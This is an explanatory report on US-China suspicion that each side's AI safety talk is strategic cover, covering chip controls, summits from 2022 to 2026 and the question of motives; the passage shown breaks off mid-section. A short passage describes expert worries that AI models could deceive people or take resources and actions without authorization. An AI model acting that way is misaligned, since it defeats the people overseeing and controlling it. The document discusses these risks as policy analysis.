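# Mutual suspicion between the United States and China that the other's AI safety talk is strategic cover

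## The dispute over AI safety between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence, and people in both governments say it could do serious harm. The two governments have found it hard to discuss this danger, partly because each suspects the other of raising it to gain an advantage.

Both suspicions surfaced in one week of September 2026. Over the weekend of September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development for safety reasons. He wrote that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, and also that the United States should slow China's progress, in part by keeping its restrictions on sales of the most advanced AI chips. On Monday, China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition"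 would disrupt the global governance of AI. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". President Donald Trump, meanwhile, warned that efforts to regulate AI would help China, and wrote on social media that America was ahead. ABC News reported these events in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), under a headline that added that each country sees the other as the problem.

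Washington and Beijing each accuse the other of using AI safety as strategic cover, meaning a stated concern used to pursue or hide a different aim. Washington accuses Beijing of talking about AI safety to win relief from the chip restrictions or gain time to catch up, while Beijing accuses Washington of using safety to justify containing China and denying it technology.

In that week's exchange, the Chinese accusation was explicit and the American one mostly implied, since Trump talked about who would gain from regulation and did not discuss Chinese motives. Amodei runs a company and does not speak for the US government. Still, Chinese readers understandably took offense, because his essay asked for China's cooperation while also calling for measures to hold China back. It could have been written by someone who sincerely feared AI and distrusted the Chinese government, or by someone who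 wanted a respectable reason to hold China back.

### Why so much of the argument is about chips

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, a group that changes every few months. Developers train these models by having computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's predictions improve. Running the finished model for millions of users takes a great deal more computing. This computing power, called compute, comes from specialized chips. A frontier training run can occupy tens of thousands of them for months.

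A government that wants to slow a rival's AI can restrict little besides chips. Research ideas spread through papers, engineers change jobs, and much of the data is on the public internet. Chips, however, are physical objects, and very few companies can make the best ones. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Washington has leverage over all of these companies and uses it through export controls, which are government limits on selling goods or technology abroad. In this dispute, the term nearly always means American limits on advanced AI chips and the tools for making them.

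Chinese developers also compete by releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most American frontier models are closed. Chinese companies are seeking wide adoption abroad with cheaper, open models, and ABC News reports that American companies have begun to use them. Open release also raises a safety concern, because a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it.

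The two governments also disagree about distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This gives the developer's model some of the stronger one's ability with much less compute. Washington has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems. Beijing responds that the United States wants to suppress Chinese companies and build a monopoly.

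How much this dispute matters depends on how far apart the two countries are in AI, and most estimates put the gap in months. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a May 2026 article in the newsletter Geopolitechs, collected several. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated an average lag of roughly seven months, though it varied a lot between models. With a gap that small, a six-month pause by the leader could close most of it, and a few large shipments of chips might also help close it. Almost any serious safety proposal would therefore also shift the two countries' positions in the race, and the side that would lose ground has a reason to doubt the other's motive.

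### What "AI safety" means, and to whom

People use the phrase "AI safety" for at least four different worries.

The first is loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its makers did not intend and cannot stop. American experts focus mostly on this, according to Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in Track II dialogues, which are talks between experts who do not represent their governments. The Americans in those talks ask whether models could learn to deceive people, or whether models given tools, memory and an open environment could begin to acquire resources and take actions without authorization.

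Another concern is misuse by criminals or terrorists. A widely discussed example in 2026 was Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security holes in software and may be able to turn them quickly into working attacks. Anthropic at first limited access to its own researchers and a small number of vetted outsiders. If only one country restricts such models, a criminal group can get an equivalent from the other, so each government has a practical interest in the other's rules, whatever it thinks of the other's motives.

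Military accidents are a separate risk. An autonomous weapon, or a system that advises commanders, might misread a situation and start or widen a fight that no human chose, even if neither side is malicious.

The last sense, control of content, is much more prominent in China. The state requires developers to keep their models from producing politically forbidden material, and a company must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launching it. In 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, described a set of standards that the regulator had issued in the name of AI safety, covering 31 main risks. Some of these would be familiar to a Western safety team, but violations of "core socialist values" come first, including "undermining national unity and social stability".

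Official talks have focused on worries both countries share. Before the leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering conversations about models behaving unexpectedly, autonomous military systems and attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools. These topics match the first three senses almost exactly. But in the expert talks that Geopolitechs describes, the Chinese participants were mostly concerned with existing practical matters, such as filing requirements, content compliance, copyright in training data and American chip restrictions.

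An American who comes to discuss rogue AI and hears about chips instead may well conclude that the Chinese delegate is changing the subject or seeking a concession. The delegate may think that chips are the subject, partly for linguistic reasons.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers usually use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against enemies. In Chinese, food safety is *shipin anquan* and national security is *guojia anquan*. An official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean protection against a malfunctioning model, a foreign cyberattack, a threat to the Communist Party's rule or an unreliable supply of foreign chips. The context often shows which meaning is intended, but it can be lost in translation.

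In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed commitments on AI *anquan*, which the English version translated as "AI safety and security". Two analysts interpreted the pledge very differently. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace saw it as evidence of a surprising consensus between Chinese and international developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks. Colville noted that ten of the signatories had also contributed to the standards with core socialist values at the top, and concluded that the companies probably understood the pledge as a Party-led initiative that prioritizes political security.

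Colville is right that Singer's reading needs this context, but the standards do not refute that reading. A company that trains its model to refuse questions about Taiwan can also test whether the model will help someone build a weapon, and the signatories may have had both in mind.

Americans who know only the loss-of-control sense of "AI safety" will see more agreement in Chinese documents than is there, while those who know about the censorship rules may dismiss real worry about accidents as censorship. In Chinese, "AI safety" uses the same word, *anquan*, as "national security", which is Washington's justification for its chip controls. A Chinese listener has probably wondered whether AI safety and the chip controls are one policy.

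English usage has also become less consistent. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration dropped "safety" from its name. In September 2026 the White House announced that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, still used "AI", at least in the English text of Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). So did the foreign minister, Wang Yi, a month later, in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

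### Chip controls and summits, 2022 to 2026

- October 2022: The US Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.
- November 2023: President Joe Biden and Xi meet at Woodside, California, and agree to open government talks on AI.
- May 2024: Officials hold those talks in Geneva. They issue no joint statement, and no second round follows.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirm that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
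- May 2026: Trump visits Beijing from May 13 to 15, the dates given in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The two governments agree to start a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports.
- September 2026: Xi visits Washington. Both governments announce a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and the White House also announces a regular dialogue.
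- November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen on November 19. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, says afterwards that they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

In the two years between the Geneva and Beijing meetings, the governments held no official talks devoted to AI. The nuclear statement came out of a general meeting between the two presidents. A few months after Geneva, the United States gathered the world's AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. According to Geopolitechs, Trump's administration was at first cool towards safety talks and dealt with Beijing mainly about chips and compute. Only the Track II exchanges stayed fairly active.

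Geopolitechs tentatively suggests that Mythos frightened Washington into resuming talks. By July, Chinese state media and commentators were saying that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China signed up 28 partner countries at a conference in Shanghai that month (Asia Times, 2026). The Shanghai partnerships cannot explain the resumption, because a US Treasury official had already said on April 24 that AI would be on the agenda in Beijing. But a more general fear of a shrinking lead could have contributed by then, along with alarm about Mythos.

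Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, noted on September 19 that the May talks in Beijing had led to no signed agreement and no chip shipments. Expectations for the Washington talks were also low. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought a formal agreement might be "near impossible" and said it would be enough for the two presidents to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries.

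The two governments did somewhat better than that, but they left the details open. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the new channel. The governments also did not agree on what the dialogue was for. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that it must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). When asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for the world, Guo said the United Nations should be the main channel.

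By 2026, the two sides had more or less swapped public positions. At Geneva, the Americans had pressed their concerns about misuse, and the Chinese had complained about restrictions. In Washington in 2026, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the same contrast in Shenzhen.

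The swap in positions makes it harder for China to accuse the United States of using AI safety to contain it, because the American president campaigns against AI regulation and makes little use of safety language. The chip controls continued, however, and the Commerce Department tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The accusation now applies mostly to American companies and to officials who defend the controls on security grounds. Among suspicious Americans, the swap strengthens the belief that Beijing wants time to catch up, because the most prominent call for safeguards now comes from the leader of the country that is behind. A Chinese leader who was worried about AI would also make that call.

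Trump told NBC after the Shenzhen summit that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reported on November 28, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the military pledge would work. By December 5, neither had announced anything further. Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne lists import duty cuts and the fate of the tariff truce as the unfinished business for that meeting.

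## Sincere, strategic and mixed motives

People who accuse a government of using AI safety as strategic cover often conflate two claims. The weaker claim is that the government benefits from its safety talk, which is nearly always true because the gap between the two countries is so small. The stronger claim is that the government talks this way because of that benefit and would stop without it. Only the stronger claim is an accusation, and evidence for the weaker claim does not establish it.

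The Global Times staff report *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) concluded that the American executives were trying to keep their market dominance and had no altruistic concern about safety. Its evidence was that their companies were adding computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares to the public. This shows that the companies want to make money. The executives might also be frightened of the technology, but the report more or less assumed that they could not have both motives.

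### Four kinds of speaker

A government that says it fears losing control of AI and asks its rival to accept limits could be in any of four positions.

A government that makes a safety argument may not believe in the danger at all. Its officials may know that such arguments are respectable and use one to get something else, such as chips or time. This is pretext, which is what most people mean by "cover".

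A government has mixed motives if it believes AI is dangerous and also benefits from saying so. Individuals can have mixed motives too. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, has warned for years that AI systems are unreliable and hard to control. Zhang is also chief scientist at RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three such researchers, points out that this is an incentive to stress the danger. But the belief could have come before the financial interest, since someone worried about unsafe AI might well join a company like RealAI.

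A government with rival-only remedies believes in the danger but proposes measures that would restrict only its rival. If it is ahead in chips, it might favour chip controls and oppose any limits on its own laboratories. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Pakistan warned the UN Security Council against something similar in September 2026, saying that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Such a government may still be honest, since it may think its rival is the one likely to cause the disaster. The rival will find it very hard to tell this belief from pretext, because it faces the same restrictions either way.

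Finally, a government may believe in the danger and be willing to give up part of its lead, some revenue or some secrecy to reduce it. It can do this out of self-interest, because a catastrophe would harm it too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that both countries have a vital interest in averting a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

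### Strategic does not mean insincere

Of these four governments, only the one using a pretext is insincere. The others may all choose their words for advantage and still be telling the truth. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, published in Global Times two days after Amodei's essay, Chen (2026) wrote that a "winner" of the AI race could not escape its safety risks. Many American safety researchers would agree. Chen used the point to criticise Washington, and a reader cannot tell from the article whether the newspaper's editors worry about rogue AI or simply found a useful argument.

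A policy can also reduce a real risk even when some of its supporters want it for other reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this with American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they closed legal sellers for a day. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, notes that such alliances "need not be cynical". But when the magazine Reason applied Yandle's idea to AI, after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a government agency to license powerful systems, it called the result "cozy crony capitalism".

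Roytburg similarly observes that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the demands of the safety regime that Altman and Amodei have been promoting, which involves extensive testing and verification. Even if that were the only reason they want it, a competent test would still catch a model that helps people make biological weapons. An official who is sincerely terrified of AI, meanwhile, might write a rule that achieves nothing.

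### The counterfactual test

One way to separate these cases is to ask whether the speaker would say and do the same with nothing to gain from the rival. In principle this is the right question, because the accusation is that the prospect of gain causes the safety talk, and the natural way to check a causal claim is to remove the cause and see whether the effect remains.

Suppose a country called Alder is eight months ahead of another, Birch, in AI. Each proposes a one-year mutual slowdown, but they have different terms in mind.

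Birch proposes a ceiling, under which neither country may train a model more capable than Alder's best current one. Birch would reach the ceiling in eight months at its usual pace, erasing Alder's lead. Alder proposes a freeze, under which neither country may train anything more capable than what it already has. Alder would still be ahead by the same amount a year later. Both governments call their plan a mutual slowdown for safety, and each would be better placed under its own plan than under the other's.

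The test is whether each government would still accept a slowdown on the terms that favour its rival. If Birch only wanted to catch up, it would have no use for a freeze, and if Alder only wanted to protect its lead, it would refuse a ceiling. A government that agrees to such terms probably has some other reason for wanting a slowdown, most obviously fear of AI.

A refusal is harder to interpret. Birch's leaders might really be afraid of rogue AI but turn down the freeze because they are even more afraid of living under a permanently stronger Alder. The test shows whether the fear of AI is strong enough to make a government act without other motives, not whether the fear exists. A government with mixed motives could pass or fail.

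Birch might also be sincere and still hope that Alder will do the work. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese AI companies have a similar attitude. He said they see themselves as fast followers and think they can piggyback on American laboratories' work on alignment and security.

Even if Birch agrees to a freeze, its motive may not be safety. It might have run out of chips and be unable to advance anyway, or it might intend to cheat.

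The main difficulty in judging a real government's motives is that nobody can remove what it gains from talking about safety and see whether it still does so. In 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of frontier AI from a summit in Britain. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, could not tell whether the signing reflected genuine concern or geopolitical manoeuvring. The declaration required nothing new of its signatories, and Chinese officials already worried about being shut out of international rule-making, so they had good reason to sign whatever they thought of the risks.

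The best available test of sincerity is to look at what people say when they have little to gain from the rival country. Most of the statements in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* are in Chinese, and many come from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. The essay points out that this would be a very ineffective way to fool foreigners, which is a good argument against pretext in these scientists' case. They may still have other incentives. The essay allows that some Chinese experts may take up AI safety largely to place themselves among the world's farsighted technologists, and prominent people in China generally avoid contradicting the Party in public. These scientists also would not be the ones deciding whether China keeps an agreement.

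Sheehan reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that concern about AI taking jobs has risen sharply in China over the past two years and seems to have reached high-level Party officials. The concern is probably sincere, because Beijing cannot easily use it to bargain for chips. But it doesn't show that officials are also worried about losing control of AI.

Gains from third countries complicate the test further. In July 2026 China launched an international AI organisation and promoted it to developing countries as a way to share the technology. Even if the United States had nothing left to offer, Chinese safety talk might still win support from countries such as Pakistan. Because tests like this are hard to run, theorists of signalling look instead for actions that an insincere government would lose too much by imitating.

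### Whose motives?

So far we have treated Alder and Birch as if each had a single set of motives. Real governments are made up of many people who want different things, and "Beijing" and "Washington" are shorthand for them.

Chinese reactions to the September slowdown proposals were mixed. After the foreign ministry attacked Amodei's essay, some foreign observers concluded that China had rejected cooperation on safety outright. But Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that much of the Chinese technology and policy community was sceptical without rejecting the idea. Some influential policy people said in conversation that they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in slowing down as one response. Even the official attacks were mostly about how Amodei had described China and said little about the slowdown itself.

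These differences partly follow bureaucratic lines. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP 2026), a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, gives a rough map of them. The Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator put control of information first. The economic planning and industry ministries want fast adoption, under a national plan to push the use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices above 70 percent by 2027. A smaller group, which includes the science ministry and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, works on frontier risks and seems to have much less power. In a September essay, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with hostile forces using faked video to stir up unrest. Chen may well be entirely sincere about that danger, but it is not the one that most worries American safety researchers.

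On the American side, two of Trump's closest economic aides spent much of 2026 fighting over chip exports. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, publicly criticised Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, for failing to act against a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Lutnick had resisted new restrictions because he thought they would start a trade war, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*. Lutnick's department issued the tighter rule in November, but the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed its drafting. Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman (2026) report in *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* that Trump said he understood "both sides" hours after the White House ordered the crackdown.

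Bessent also told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, that Washington was willing to discuss those risks. He then announced that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. A suspicious Chinese official will notice that he also pushed for tighter chip controls, which makes the safety offer look like a pretext. But someone who feared both dangerous AI and a stronger China would probably act the same way. Lutnick, whose department houses CAISI, favored looser chip controls than Bessent, for reasons that apparently had little to do with AI safety.

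A government's motives for a policy may be mixed because one official has both sincere and strategic reasons, or because officials differ in their reasons. The difference matters for predictions because, in the second case, dismissing a single official can remove the sincere motive.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that in the United States, companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI. So a president could sincerely promise restraint and still need a law, or the companies' agreement, to deliver it.

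Treating a rival country as one speaker also makes suspicion very hard to refute. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium on AI development would mean losing the edge to China, while Amodei was asking for a slowdown. The Chinese experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) took both positions as evidence of one plan to contain China. They were partly right, since both men do want America to stay ahead. But if calling for a slowdown and refusing one both count as containment, it is hard to see what an American could say that would count as evidence against such a plan.

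### When motive matters

Suppose Alder gives in and agrees to Birch's ceiling. If Birch only wanted to catch up, it loses its reason to keep the agreement when it reaches the ceiling in the eighth month. If it also fears AI, it still has a reason to keep it. Alder needs to know Birch's motive to predict what Birch will do once it has caught up.

Motive also affects what a government does with the gaps in an agreement. A ceiling on model capability, for example, might not limit how many copies of a model a country can use for weapons research. A government that feared AI would have some reason to point out this gap, while an opportunistic one would keep quiet and exploit it, much as Yandle's bootleggers supported a ban on Sunday liquor sales because they planned to keep selling.

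Motive matters much less when a measure reduces the danger by itself and both sides can check that it is in place. During the Cold War, the United States shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union. Sheehan cites this as an example of safety technology that a state would want even its adversary to have. Americans were safer if Soviet warheads were less likely to go off by accident, whatever Soviet leaders thought of the United States. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the main powers have learned how to monitor an adversary through decades of arms control, and that they could apply this expertise to frontier AI. Motive would still matter for anything the monitors could not see.

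The two sides may disagree about when to ask about each other's motives. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can build trust gradually, whereas in China's diplomatic culture trust is more often a precondition for cooperation. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, adds that both sides first weigh any proposal by whether it "advantage[s] the other side". If Xiao is right about trust, an American negotiator might offer inspections so that neither side has to judge the other's motives, while a Chinese negotiator might want to settle the question of motive before discussing inspections.

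Xiao nevertheless recommends narrow cooperation that does not depend on trust, such as exchanging information about AI failures and accidents. If Birch reported that a common training method had made one of its models deceptive, Alder's engineers could try the method and see whether it had the same effect.

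## Washington's argument that Beijing wants chips and time

Many people in Washington would accept the kind of narrow exchange that Xiao recommends but still doubt that Beijing wants it for safety's sake. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, has stated that doubt more directly than most. In May 2026, Domino Theory, a magazine based in Taiwan, reported that McGuire thinks China sees the American wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions that would let it close the gap in AI.

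The full argument, put together from what McGuire and other critics have said, has five premises:

1. China trails at the frontier and is short of compute, so a slowdown or looser chip controls would help it more than the United States.
2. Chinese officials bring up chips when Americans try to discuss safety.
3. Chinese policy documents ask for AI safety and for an end to technology barriers in the same text.
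4. Beijing breaks its commitments, so it would take what an agreement gave it and ignore the rest.
5. Chinese companies copy American models and evade the chip controls, which shows that China's real aim is to catch up.

The conclusion is that Beijing's safety talk is strategic cover for getting chips and time, but most critics defend only part of this. McGuire himself supports a safety dialogue, provided it excludes export controls and Washington tightens them anyway. He would even accept "modest constraints" on American AI, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

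### How far behind China is

Geopolitechs collected the following estimates in May 2026.

| Who made the estimate | When | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and the best American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | By May 2026 | Chinese and American models, on average | About 7 months |
| Dario Amodei | Spring 2026 | Chinese frontier models and Mythos | 6 to 12 months |
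| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | By May 2026 | Chinese and American models | About 6 months |
| Stanford University's AI Index | March 2026 | The best model from each country | About 2.7 percent |

A lag in months measures how long Chinese models take to reach a level that American models have already reached. Differences in test scores can make the two countries look closer than the lag does. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the top American models scored 79.2 percent and the top Chinese models 78.8. On LMArena, where people choose between two answers without knowing which model wrote them, the American lead was 27.7 Elo points. Under the standard Elo formula, people would have preferred the American model about 54 percent of the time. On expert-level tasks the lead grew to 46.3 points, or about 57 percent. Hard tasks are a better guide to the frontier because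 a somewhat older model can do well on easy ones.

All these figures are at least six months old, which matters because the gap itself is about six months. But they all show that China was behind, and Chinese developers have said so too. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the *Los Angeles Times* that the heads of top Chinese laboratories had been vocal about their lack of compute, and that some had said they might never catch up (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

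It is less clear that a slowdown or looser controls would help China most. Whether a slowdown helps the country that is behind depends on the terms. A freeze, for example, would preserve the leader's advantage. Countries that are behind often refuse to negotiate limits for fear of making their position permanent. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, points out in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that China appears to be racing for parity in nuclear weapons rather than negotiating from behind, and sees this as the stronger parallel to AI. If the parallel holds, a China that cared only about catching up might prefer to avoid safety talks.

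Looser chip controls would help Chinese laboratories, but a lack of money is also holding them back. Sheehan told the *Los Angeles Times* that OpenAI's valuation was near $800 billion, while leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion each. Beijing may not want American chips very much. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that Chinese officials are steering companies towards domestic suppliers, mainly Huawei, because they prefer a temporary disadvantage to permanent dependence on the United States. Consistent with this, Fudan University reports that Trump said in May that China had chosen not to buy Nvidia's H200 chips.

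Bessent makes a milder version of the argument. He told CNBC that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because America was ahead, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). He may well be right, but America's lead could motivate a frightened government as well as an opportunistic one. China had no access to Mythos, which could find holes in Chinese banks' software as easily as in American banks'. A country with no control over the most dangerous systems has more reason to worry about accidents and misuse.

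### The Geneva talks

The main evidence that Chinese officials change the subject to chips comes from the meeting in Geneva on May 14, 2024.

Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. Its other members came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting with Chhabra and Center. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) and the Chinese account that Geopolitechs translated both list the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office in Yang's delegation.

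The Americans talked about making AI systems safe, secure and trustworthy, and raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese delegates said AI should be "people-centred" and that the United Nations should lead on governing it. They also took what the ministry called a "stern stance" on American restrictions. Both sides agreed AI brings risks as well as opportunities.

American participants were disappointed. Four people who attended told the *Los Angeles Times* that the Chinese delegates had dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames a mismatch between the American technical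 experts, who came to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese foreign policy experts, "who were motivated to lift export controls". MacCarthy and Schonander describe the delegations in much the same way.

The official lists make the mismatch look less complete. The Cyberspace Administration regulates Chinese AI models, so it was an obvious agency to bring, although its presence doesn't show whether the people it sent knew much about frontier AI. The United States had also raised the subject of chips before the talks began, when a senior American official told reporters that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. The Commerce Department, which writes the chip controls, had people at the talks, so Chinese delegates had an unusually good opportunity to complain about the controls.

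Chinese officials also complain about chips at meetings that have little to do with AI safety. When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, Xi objected to the chip controls in his opening remarks. Sullivan told reporters afterwards that Chinese officials at all levels had been doing so in public and in private (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). Their complaints about chips at an AI safety meeting are therefore very weak evidence of why they came.

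Biden refused to relax the chip controls in Lima, but Xi still joined him in the statement on nuclear weapons. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) calls it the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on AI's national-security risks. The statement required little of China, which may never have intended to let AI decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Still, Beijing did not make joining it conditional on getting chips. According to Fudan University's account, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in May 2026 that chip controls had not been a major topic at the Beijing summit.

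The Geneva talks fit poorly with the charge that China uses AI safety as strategic cover. A government using safety as a pretext would presumably exaggerate the danger, but by the Americans' own account, the Chinese delegates played it down. This suggests that the delegates cared little about losing control of AI or had no authority to discuss it, not that they were pretending to care.

The suspicion fits 2026 better, when Xi was urging safeguards in public, and a critic could say that Beijing had learned by then how useful safety language is. The appearance of Mythos in the meantime could also explain the change, and Sullivan thinks China's interest is real. He told the *Los Angeles Times* that Xi and Wang Yi had seemed convinced in private that the two countries needed to cooperate on AI, though with much less urgency than the Americans felt, and that their urgency has since increased.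 Chinese officials and former officials have also raised the subject themselves. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, according to AI Safety in China's *China, US launch AI dialogue*.

Beijing may also have strategic reasons for talking that are unrelated to chips, and an American official who looks only for a request for chips would miss them. Before Geneva, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment suggested to the South China Morning Post (2024) that Beijing might want to gain insight and influence through international discussions and to show that China is a responsible power.

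### Safety and access in the same document

In October 2023, a year after the first major American chip controls, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, China's main statement on how the world should govern AI. It has eleven recommendations, and critics who argue that Beijing wants chips and time can find support for both claims in two adjacent ones.

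The fourth recommendation says that every country should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It calls for sharing AI knowledge and making AI technologies publicly available "under open-source terms". It opposes forming exclusive groups to "obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It does not mention chips or the United States, but "unilateral coercive measures" is Beijing's usual term for sanctions and similar restrictions, and most diplomats would have understood the reference.

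The fifth recommendation could have come from a Western safety institute. Under it, testing would be based on levels of risk, and developers would make their systems easier to explain and predict. They would also ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace.

The text lists the two recommendations next to each other, along with others on privacy, discrimination and the rights of developing countries, but does not make either depend on the other. China does not offer to test its models if Washington lifts the controls, or threaten to stop testing if Washington keeps them. Diplomatic documents often collect whatever a government wants at the time, so putting two requests in one document is weak evidence that China made the first to obtain the second.

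A better objection to the Initiative is that its parts conflict. Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a country that followed the fourth recommendation literally might be unable to keep a dangerous model under the control that the fifth demands. The Initiative does not say which recommendation takes priority. If Beijing mainly wanted to reduce the danger, one might expect an exception for the most dangerous models, but there is none. The omission could also be innocent, since few governments had worked out a policy on such models in 2023.

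Some of Beijing's safety language may also mean less than it appears to. Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI at a conference in July 2026, and Kimmel notes that in cybersecurity such words can refer to protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats. The ambiguity again comes from *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". The Initiative's phrase about human control is harder to read as a reference to foreign threats.

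China has continued to discuss AI's benefits and its safety together. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls AI an "international public good" in its second sentence, then links global solidarity to both realising AI's potential and keeping it safe. If AI is a public good, withholding it is hard to justify. That argument suits China, which is under export controls, and the many poorer countries it wants as partners.

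### Broken commitments

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, has said there is no "tradition of integrity and keeping commitments in the Chinese Communist Party". He was speaking about a one-year trade truce at a conference held by Kharon, a research company. As an example, he said Beijing had broken its promise to preserve Hong Kong's autonomy.

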